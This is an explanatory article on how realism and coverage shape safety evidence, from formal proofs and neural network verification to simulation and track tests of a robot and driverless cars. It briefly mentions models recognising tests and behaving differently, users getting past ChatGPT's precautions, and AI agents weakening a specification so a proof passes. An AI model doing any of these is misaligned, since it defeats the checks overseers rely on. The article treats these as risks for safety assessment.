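# Realism and coverage in safety evidence for AI systems

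## What realism and coverage mean in safety evidence

Safety evidence is what engineers, regulators and buyers use to judge whether an AI system will behave acceptably in practice. Most of it comes from mathematical proof, simulation or trials of the real system. A robot that hands an object to a person is a useful first example because the task is small but someone could still get hurt.

BERT 2, a humanoid robot torso with two arms at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, works with a person to assemble a table. The person gives a signal, and BERT 2 picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person answers, looks at the object and pulls on it gently. The robot's sensing systems then give yes-or-no readings of whether the person's head is turned towards the object (gaze), whether the person is taking its weight (pressure) and whether a hand is on it (location). The robot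 should let go if all three readings are positive within a time limit, and otherwise hold on. How could anyone know that it will do this safely with every person it might face?

### Requirements, models and the two measures

Engineers first turn "safely" into something people can check by writing requirements, which are statements of what a system must or must not do. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) set out eight requirements for BERT 2 in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, drawing on international robot standards. For instance, the robot must not hand over the object if the person is not ready, and its hand must move at less than 250 millimetres per second whenever the robot is within 10 centimetres of the person.

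Verification checks a system against its requirements. Validation checks that the system suits its actual purpose and users. Engineers often group the two as "V&V", and the current standard from the engineering association IEEE (2024) covers both. NIST, the US standards agency, ties validation to "a specific intended use or application". If an engineer measures the hand of the robot BERT 2 moving at 240 millimetres per second, they have verified that it meets the limit of 250. Validation must establish whether 250 is slow enough to avoid injuring a person's fingers, which measuring the hand's speed can't show.

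Nearly all of this work uses a system model, which stands in for the real system and its surroundings. The model may be a set of equations, a simulator or a laboratory rig. Webster and colleagues count the rig as a system model, which seems right because in their laboratory an operator pressed a key to relay the person's spoken commands to the robot.

Realism is how closely the thing examined, and its surroundings, match the real system in real use. It is rarely a single quantity. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, built a simulator for the handover in which the robot's control program was the genuine one, a physics engine replaced its body, and the person was a floating head and hand. That is high realism for the software and low realism for the human. (With language models there is a further complication, evaluation awareness, meaning that a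 model may recognise a test as a test.)

Coverage is the share of relevant cases that a method examines. People often quote a coverage figure without saying which cases they count as relevant, and the figure means little without that information.

### The diagonal

Safety evidence comes from three kinds of method. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. Its best-known form is model checking, in which a program examines every state that a finite model can reach. Simulation-based testing runs the system, or its software, in an artificial environment on a sample of cases and checks the results. A real-world trial runs the actual system under real or nearly real conditions.

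Webster and colleagues placed formal verification, simulation and experiments with the physical robot along a diagonal, from high coverage and low realism to low coverage and high realism. They call coverage "coverability" and define it as how much of its own system model a technique can analyse. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) applied the same framework to automated vehicles in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, and described coverage against realism as the principal trade-off between the methods.

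The requirements have a scale of their own, running from precise to expressive. Take the requirement that the robot shall hand over the object if the person is ready. In plain English it can refer to anything a reader understands, including a person's readiness, but two readers may understand it differently. As an assertion, a check written in program code, it becomes roughly: once all three sensor readings are positive, wait for the robot's decision, then confirm that it released the object. As a logical formula it becomes

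G (robotState = GPLOk ⇒ F robotState = handoverSuccessful)

where G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some later moment", and GPLOk is the state in which gaze, pressure and location have all come out positive. The formula has exactly one meaning. It also no longer mentions the person: "ready" has turned into "the sensors report ready", and those can come apart. Webster and colleagues point out a similar slip at the other end of the formula, since the model can reach "handoverSuccessful" in a case where a real person would have dropped the object.

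Some requirements cannot be translated into a logical formula. Araiza-Illan and colleagues could not write "the robot shall not close the gripper when the human is too close" in temporal logic, the family of logics to which the formula above belongs, because their formal model left out physical space. They wrote it as a program check instead and had to define "too close", which they set at 5 centimetres between the centres of the two hands, ignoring the head. A requirement that the person be satisfied with the handover is harder still to put into code, so it remains only as plain text.

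### Exhaustive over the model

A model checker examines every reachable state of a model, so its result covers only the possibilities in that model. Suppose it shows that every run of a model M satisfies a requirement φ. To conclude that every run of the real robot S also satisfies φ, we need the further premise that any behavior of S relevant to φ has a counterpart among the runs of M. More computation on M cannot establish that premise. Schwammberger and colleagues make the same point about the assumptions behind proofs, which "can only be validated externally to the proof itself".

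The formal model of the handover, for example, ran to about 300 lines and assumed a person who never loses interest and always looks, pulls and reaches correctly. Webster and colleagues chose those assumptions deliberately and stated them. But they also unintentionally left out any state in which the object slips from the robot's grip, and noticed the possibility only when they watched simulated runs. Readers can dispute a stated assumption, but they can't detect an omission like this one from the proof's result.

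The same caution applies to every other kind of coverage. For example, a team that tests 100 percent of its written requirements learns nothing about any requirements it left out.

### What coverage can count

The natural unit of coverage is the state for a formal model and may be the statement for software. BERT 2's handover program had 212 statements, and a coverage tool can record which ones a test executes. Neither count has much to do with people, so testers also count scenarios, or situations, which are combinations of what the person does and what the robot does. They also count the requirements that tests trigger. A requirement about releasing the object is triggered only in a test where the conditions for release arise, and no number of other tests will check it.

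The same tests can score very differently on these counts. In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) attached 11 monitors to the simulated handover, each a small program that checks one requirement, or one version of it, and records a pass or a failure. They also listed 20 situations that correct code should be able to reach. They derived four tests from a formal model, with particular requirements in mind, and these triggered all 11 monitors, which is 100 percent coverage of the requirements. But each run falls into only one situation, so the four tests could have covered at most four of the 20 situations, or 20 percent.

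By contrast, 100 tests assembled from random human actions triggered only nine of the 11 monitors, and a separate 100 reached seven of the 20 situations. Of that second 100, 55 reached the same situation, in which the person never activates the robot and it times out.

Coverage can also be counted over real conditions of use, weighted by how often they occur, and for safety this may be the most important count. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a working factory 90 handovers in 100 go as intended, with all three readings positive and the object released. That is one of the 20 situations, so a single test of it would cover 5 percent of the situations and 90 percent of use. The hundred random tests never reached it, so although they covered 35 percent of the situations, they would cover at most 10 percent of use.

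A weighting that reflects risk has to account for how bad each case is as well as how common it is. One of the four targeted tests ended with the robot hitting the simulated person at more than 250 millimetres per second. None of the 200 tests from the random generators, half of them steered so that the robot always started, produced any collision with the person. An event like that could make up a tiny share of use but cause most of the harm. For a new system, both frequency and severity may be guesses.

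### Why the trade-off is only a tendency

A trade-off is likely mostly because resources are limited. Adding detail to a formal model multiplies its states. Ten yes-or-no variables allow 1,024 combinations and thirty allow more than a billion, so modellers leave things out to keep the computation feasible. A simulator can include far more physical detail, but each run takes computing time, and positions and speeds vary continuously, so testers have to sample. Trials require people's time and expensive equipment, and they face ethical limits that the other methods don't. Webster and colleagues needed an ethics committee's approval before ten volunteers could take objects from BERT 2, and a committee would be very unlikely to approve a trial designed to find out how hard the robot can hit someone.

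The trade-off between realism and coverage need not always hold, and Webster and colleagues say only that there is "generally" one. A device as simple as an electronic lock with a few dozen states might be modelled almost completely and checked exhaustively. Three runs of a crude simulator would do badly on both measures. In the handover tests, choosing the tests better raised coverage of requirements from nine monitors to 11 with 96 fewer tests, in the same simulator and at the same level of realism. The diagonal is perhaps best read as a rough picture of how much realism and coverage a given budget allows, which better tools or a narrower task can shift.

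### The safety case

To decide whether a system is safe, many industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

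On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle forum adopted global rules for fully automated driving. The rules are based on the safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must draw on simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). That list does not mention formal proof. This is in some tension with *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, in which Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argued that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. A manufacturer could presumably still offer a proof as one item in its argument.

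Both measures appear in the rules under other names. Realism appears as the credibility criteria that virtual test tools must meet, and coverage appears through the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that manufacturers must describe these conditions down to road type, weather, lighting and the other road users present. Assessors can then measure any claimed coverage against that description. But the draft set no numerical performance thresholds. If a manufacturer has driven millions of simulated kilometres in snow and very few real ones, it has to argue that the simulated kilometres are good enough, and the authority has to decide whether to accept that argument.

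## Formal proof and how far it reaches

If a manufacturer offered regulators a proof, it would probably cover one small part of a car's behaviour, such as joining a road. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers should wait for a large enough gap, and Schwammberger and colleagues plan to use model checking to test whether automated cars obey such rules.

### A junction small enough to search

Suppose a driverless car has to cross a cycle lane. The car is approaching, waiting or crossing, and the lane is clear or occupied, which makes six states. Time moves in steps, and in each step:

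- an approaching car pulls up and waits;
- a waiting car starts to cross if the lane is clear, and otherwise keeps waiting;
- a crossing car drives off and another one approaches;
- the lane ends up clear or occupied, whatever the car does.

An engineer might write two requirements, with G for "always" and F for "eventually", as before, ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and":

Safety: G ¬(car = crossing ∧ lane = occupied)

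Liveness: G (car = waiting ⇒ F car = crossing)

A safety property rules out something bad, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Engineers need both, because a car that never crosses still satisfies the safety property.

The model checker starts with the car approaching and the lane clear. It lists every state that one step can lead to, then every state that a further step can lead to, and checks each one against the safety formula. After one step the car is waiting, with the lane clear or occupied. If the lane is clear, the car starts to cross in the next step, but the lane can change in that same step. So the search reaches a forbidden state almost at once, and the program prints the route to it:

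approaching, clear → waiting, clear → crossing, occupied

A model checker can print the steps that lead to a failure, such as a car detecting a gap and a cyclist entering it while the car pulls out. These steps are called a counterexample, and they are often the model checker's most useful output.

The engineer could repair the design by letting the car see further. The lane is now empty, has a cyclist nearby, or has a cyclist in the car's path. A nearby cyclist reaches the car's path one step later, and another may follow close behind. The car sets off only when the lane is empty. The search reaches eight of the nine possible combinations and then finds no new ones. It never reaches the ninth, in which the car and cyclist meet, which proves the safety property for every run of the model, however long.

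The liveness property fails, though. If cyclists keep coming, the lane alternates between "nearby" and "in the path" forever while the car waits. The engineer can make the property hold by assuming that the lane keeps becoming empty, but searching nine states can't establish whether that is true at rush hour. The safety proof also tacitly assumes that every cyclist is visible for a full step before reaching the car, so it doesn't cover a cyclist who shoots out of a driveway.

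### When the states multiply

Twenty cyclists and a car, each with three possible positions, make 3²¹ combinations, or more than ten billion. Five road users, each in any of 100 places at any of ten speeds, make 10¹⁵. A program checking a million combinations per second would take more than 30 years to visit them all. Computer scientists call this rapid growth state explosion. They reduce it by merging states whose differences don't affect the requirement, or by handling large sets of states as single formulas. These techniques help a great deal, but merging states safely takes skill.

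Engineers also tend to prove one property at a time. Schwammberger and colleagues point out that analysing several together can become very complex, so a car might provably obey each traffic rule separately and still reach a junction where two rules conflict. They propose looking for such conflicts in simulation.

Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each step and calculates how likely a requirement is to hold. Suppose a cyclist enters a clear lane in the six-state junction in one step out of 100. The car then meets a cyclist in 1 percent of crossings, and the chance of at least one meeting in 100 crossings is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The calculation is exact, but somebody has to watch the lane to check the one-in-100 figure. The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues lists a use of this method on a swarm of foraging robots, with the PRISM tool.

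In theorem proving, a person or program derives the requirement from stated assumptions, without enumeration, and a computer checks every step. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b needs v²/2b metres to stop, so one proof can cover every speed by showing that the car stops in time whenever the gap is longer than that. Luckcuck and colleagues list proofs of this general kind for surgical robots and for the navigation of ground vehicles. But the value of b has to be measured on the road. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, and on ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 200.

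### Neural networks

The inputs to a neural network usually vary continuously, so there is no list of states to search. A verifier instead takes a whole region of inputs and calculates limits that the outputs can't exceed for any input in that region.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x − y and another computes y − x, and both replace any negative result with zero. The output is their sum, and the requirement is that it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper limit of 2. That limit is too loose to prove the requirement because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which can't happen. A verifier can get a tighter limit by splitting the inputs into two cases. Where x is at least y, the second neuron is zero and the output is at most 1. Where y is larger, the first neuron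 is zero and the output is again at most 1. The requirement therefore holds for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

Calculating limits on each layer's values from the limits on the previous layer is called bound propagation, and splitting the problem into cases is called branch and bound. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so this approach also faces a form of state explosion.

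The best public measure of progress is an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. Eleven teams entered, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The questions varied enormously in what they asked:

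| Network | Size | Region of inputs to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons | Ranges of five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | Two to six input dimensions | Every state within set limits |
| Vision transformers | Two or three layers | One small photo, each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 |
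| Indoor object recognition | Four or six convolutional layers | One view, with the camera shifted by, for example, ten micrometres |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | One photo, with between one and all 150,528 pixel values changed |

For networks with a handful of inputs, people try to prove properties that hold over large regions of the input space, and these properties can matter directly for safety. For image networks, they try to prove properties of the immediate neighbourhood of one picture. Such a proof covers all of that neighbourhood but not the next picture the camera takes. The choice of requirement is partly forced, since nobody can write a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". People can, however, write down the requirement that the label shouldn't change when the pixels barely do.

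Even these questions can take a long time to answer. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 of them about six image classifiers that researchers had trained to make such proofs possible. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each question and ran out of time on 2,994, or 5 percent. One classifier labelled 83.5 percent of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0 percent that small pixel changes would not alter the label.

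A verifier is also a program, so it can have bugs. The competition organisers award 10 points for a right answer and subtract 150 for a wrong one. They recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an early prototype. Many verifiers also model the network with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses rounded ones, so even a proof about "the network itself" applies to a slightly idealised version of it. An input very close to the boundary may therefore pass on one computer and fail on another.

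### Language models

Checking a language model on every possible prompt is infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word pieces) allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier with access only to inputs and outputs may, in the worst case, have to try all of them. Researchers have therefore proved narrower claims.

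Some researchers have worked with very small models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved minimum accuracies for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, whose only task was to find the largest number in a list. Others verify one component of a larger system. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The classifier works on numerical summaries of sentences, which are produced by a larger language model that the proof does not cover.

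Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyzed all of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. They let the numbers that represent each token vary, but only by about 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token, so that range contains no other text a user could type. Their whole-network results also rest partly on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety margin added, which is weaker than a strict proof. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified properties of small open models one layer at a time because, they write, verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

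*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) has the result closest to a practical safety question. Its verifier takes one prompt and explores the tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A separate program labels each finished reply as acceptable or not. If the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 0.6 and the unacceptable ones 0.1, the true probability of an acceptable reply lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and further search narrows the range. The method works on the real weights of models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

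That gives high realism for the model and, with enough computing time, high coverage of its likely replies, but only for a single prompt. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled them and found, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts they considered were risky, for every model and task. Their headline results show models to be unsafe. The guarantee also depends on the checking program, which may be a fallible classifier.

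None of this proves that a frontier model will behave acceptably whatever its users type, and nobody appears to have published such a proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee may apply to the system's outputs, so perhaps nobody needs to understand the network or prove anything about its inside. For example, if a language model translates a program from C to Rust, a verifier can try to prove that the new program behaves like the old one, regardless of how the model produced it.

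The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can audit. For a driverless car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would describe the road, the weather and other road users. The car would carry monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and would switch to a backup system when they don't.

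Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it could provide. The levels for world models range from having no model, through trained black-box simulators, to abstractions proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven levels, with ordinary testing near the bottom. They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss failures that an adversary later finds. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

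Most published criticism concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even if they did, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* about proofs that depend on human biology, where scientists can't yet say what much of our RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds calls the required modelling "wildly past the state of the art", and considers verified software worthwhile but no substitute for work on AI safety.

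Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing a person to take any of a set of actions and requiring safety in every case. This is sound, but the wider the set, the less the system can provably do. They also give a formula for how quickly small errors add up. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability falls to 37 percent after 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second.

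They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. It isn't clear that this follows, because a safety proof needs accurate predictions for every course of action the system might take, not just for one that a planner gets to choose.

Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right and may be the best argument for the approach, but it is a stronger reason to write the assumptions down than to trust the guarantee. Learned world models don't remove the difficulty either. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can still lead to dangerous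 decisions.

Writing the specification is just as hard in open-ended settings. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that formalising "never give harmful advice" would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on so many facts about the person who follows it. A simpler stand-in for harm could fail once a capable system optimises against it. They consider narrow tasks more promising in the near term, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, suggests replacing learned networks with ordinary code where possible. In the talk's toy example, an automated tool extracted the algorithm that a network had learned for addition and rewrote it in Python. Researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

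The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann (2026) explains that AI has progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme has cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. This aim is narrower than the original but probably more achievable. The programme will start with cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

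### Cheaper proofs

Those tools are arriving as proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, wrote computer-checked solutions to three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026 researchers were using AI to formalize proofs from their own work. Ladner and Althoff, for example, used generative AI to turn the proofs in their paper into a form that a computer could check.

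This matters for safety because labour has long been the main obstacle to verifying real software. Ammann writes that proof effort has "historically scaled poorly with system size". If agents can do the work, engineers might verify whole subsystems instead of just a few critical components. They don't have to trust the agents, since a small checking program can confirm each step. AI can also help build verifiers. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool in the 2026 competition, is "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote it from people's plain-language instructions. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the main track.

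But cheaper labour won't necessarily make it possible to prove properties of large neural networks. Gross and colleagues found that short proofs depended on understanding how their tiny transformer worked. The main obstacle was a build-up of small errors with no apparent structure, which a short argument can't summarise. An AI mathematician may find better arguments than people have, but if parts of a network follow no simple pattern, there may be no short proof.

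Making a proof easier to produce does not make its premises true. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant centuries before anyone proved it, but a specification for a driverless car could fill a book and still omit something important, such as the driveway. Ammann expects that as proofs get easier, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. A particular danger is that agents that write both the specification and the proof could make the proof easy by weakening the specification. For example, a car that never crosses the cycle lane would easily meet a specification that covered only safety.

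### Where proof is the strongest evidence

Proof works best when the system model can be almost identical to the system. Software comes closest, since a prover can work from the code that will run. Proof can then combine high realism with complete coverage of the program's possible behaviours, which testing can rarely do. It is the strongest evidence available that two programs always give the same result, that a program never touches memory it has no right to use, or that no order of messages can leave two components waiting for each other forever. That last failure might occur in only one ordering in billions, so testers could easily never see it. Ammann cites a US defence research programme in which expert testers made sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified components withstood them. These components included the seL4 microkernel (the core of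 an operating system).

The same is true of small networks with few inputs and a clear numerical requirement, such as the 300-neuron aircraft adviser, as long as the claim is about the advice and not about whether the pilot follows it. Proof can also help with a larger AI system if engineers put a simple monitor and a backup controller around it. They can then try to prove that the combination stays within safe limits whatever the network outputs, although for a car they still need a realistic model of the brakes and the road.

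Even software runs on physical machines. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs assumed that the hardware would behave as designed, and testing that assumption requires an experiment.

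## Testing in simulation

Most robots and cars are too complicated to verify as a whole, but engineers can run the real software in simulation and watch what it does.

### The parts of a test bench

Araiza-Illan and colleagues tested the handover robot BERT 2 with a four-part test bench. They adapted the method from chip makers, who also have to check many components running at once.

The test generator first lists actions for the simulated person, such as giving the start signal, waiting, announcing that they are ready and looking at the object. It then sets the details, such as a five-second start signal, a two-second wait and a head angle picked at random from a set range. An engineer can let the generator choose the sequence of actions at random or add constraints, such as requiring that the person always start the robot. Tests can also come from a formal model. The engineer uses a model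 checker to find a run in which the robot releases the object, then keeps only the person's actions from that run as the test.

The driver carries out the list by moving the simulated head and hand and sending signals to the robot's program. It also has to react to the robot, because the simulated person must wait for the robot's announcement before answering.

The checker is the set of monitors that record whether the robot meets each requirement. Unlike a proof, a monitor can't show that something never happens, only that it didn't happen before the run ended.

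The coverage collector records which requirements, situations and lines of code the tests have reached. Anything they haven't reached is a coverage hole. The random tests never reached the lines that release the object, and a better test filled that hole. But a hole can also mean that a bug makes the situation impossible, that the requirement is misstated, or that the simulator can't produce the right conditions.

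Different test generators find different faults. The random tests missed the collision with the person, but in two of the first hundred, Araiza-Illan and colleagues found that the gripper closed too near the person's hand. This never happened in the steered or model-derived tests. A simulated person who ignores the procedure probably puts their hand in places that a cooperative one doesn't.

For cars, the generator also has to make other road users move plausibly. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) let an engineer describe an overtaking manoeuvre in a few lines: one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead of it. A solver works out a sequence of manoeuvres, a motion planner turns it into trajectories, and a monitor confirms that the result matches the description. Each description allows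 a huge number of concrete cases. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) cites a count of 1.8 × 10³⁷ for a single overtaking assistant, so testers have to choose which cases to run.

### Sampling and searching

Testers should choose simulated cases according to what they want to know. If they draw cases at random, with the same frequencies as in real use, the share that fail estimates the failure rate. Twenty failures in 1,000 runs suggest a rate of about 2 percent.

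Testers who only want to find a failure can have a program search for one. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this falsification in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The program needs a score for how close each run came to failing. If a car must stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian, the score can be the smallest distance between them minus 2.5. A negative score is a failure. A run that scores 0.3 came closer to failing than one that scores 4, so the program tries variations on it next.

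Searching for failures often finds them much faster than random sampling does, but the share of search runs that fail is not the system's failure rate. If 400 of 1,000 runs fail, that may only be because the search mostly tested conditions close to those that cause failures. A search can also keep finding one kind of failure and miss the others, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns.

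Random sampling requires a great many runs when failures are rare. Suppose a cyclist shoots out of a driveway in one crossing out of 10,000, and the car hits half of these cyclists and no one else. The true collision rate is one in 20,000. A tester who simulates 1,000 crossings has a 95 percent chance of seeing no collision. Estimating the rate to within 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence, would take about 600,000 runs.

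Importance sampling makes a rare event common in the test, then weights the results to correct for this. The tester sends a cyclist out of the driveway in half of the runs, which is 5,000 times the real rate, so each collision counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. In 1,000 runs, there will be about 500 such cyclists and 250 collisions. These count as 250/5,000, or 0.05 collisions, so the estimated collision rate is 0.05/1,000, or one in 20,000 runs. About 90 runs are now as informative as 600,000 were before. In general, if a case x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, each failure in that case counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure.

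For the method to work, the altered simulator must still be able to produce every case in which the car might fail. If some cyclists emerge from behind a parked van and the tester's version never sends one from there, the estimate leaves out those collisions. The assumed real-world frequencies must also be right. If the tester assumes that cyclists shoot out once in 10,000 crossings but the true rate is once in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and extra runs won't reveal the mistake.

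In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide which simulated drivers should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and when. The drivers otherwise behaved as in recordings of ordinary traffic. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in six million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 with the dangerous driving added. To estimate the ordinary crash rate, each crash in the dangerous traffic was therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. The method needed an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer.

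When they trained the network by a more standard method, it caused more and more crashes but gave an estimate that was too low, so a large number of crashes doesn't show that the sampling is working. They varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not the weather. Their figures match the real crash rate only if their model of ordinary traffic matches real traffic.

### A simulated junction and a real one

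In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured how well simulated results carried over to a real car. They used laser scans and photographs to build a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. In the simulation, a car running the open-source driving system Apollo turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. To be safe, the car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. About 2 percent of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe.

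That 2 percent is a share of the combinations tested, not a crash rate. The team drew each of the three numbers evenly from a range, but real pedestrians may hesitate differently.

The track tests covered seven cases: two that were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three that were safe but close to unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two that were well clear of any unsafe case (S1 and S2). In 23 runs across these cases, a real car using the Apollo driving software encountered a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

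| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (metres) | Smallest distance in each track run (metres) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
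| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Eight of the track runs used cases that had been unsafe in simulation, and five of those runs were also unsafe. In one, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In most of the other unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between giving way and trying to pass first.

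Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe. The exception was a near miss in case M3, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The other two runs of M3 went much as the simulator had predicted. One run of S1, which was expected to be a comfortable case, cleared the limit by only 29 centimetres.

These results suggest that the simulator picked out the more dangerous cases. If it had no such ability, and the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But 23 runs are too few to estimate the rates precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.2 to 32 percent for one unsafe run in 15, and 24 to 91 percent for five in eight. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were repeats of seven hand-picked cases, with one car at one junction.

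More runs would have taken a lot of staff time. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment, and around 25 runs took another half a day, at 10 to 15 minutes each. The team also left out some unsafe cases in which the pedestrian set off late, because they were hard to reproduce with the track equipment.

To measure the mismatch more closely, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with good GPS records, put the dummy's actual timing into the simulator and simulated each run five times. The five simulations of each run differed. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

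The team compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two journeys in space and time. The distance is 1 if two journeys are identical except that one is a metre off at a single point, or a second late throughout. Simulations of the same run were on average between 1.1 and 3.7 apart, whereas the real and simulated journeys were between 5.1 and 10.9 apart.

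If the distance were small and reliable, engineers could extend a guarantee to the real car by requiring that much extra clearance in simulation. An allowance of five metres is too large here, because even the safest of the seven cases cleared the limit by only 3.45 metres. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car, although it had been good enough for choosing track tests.

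### Where the simulation gap comes from

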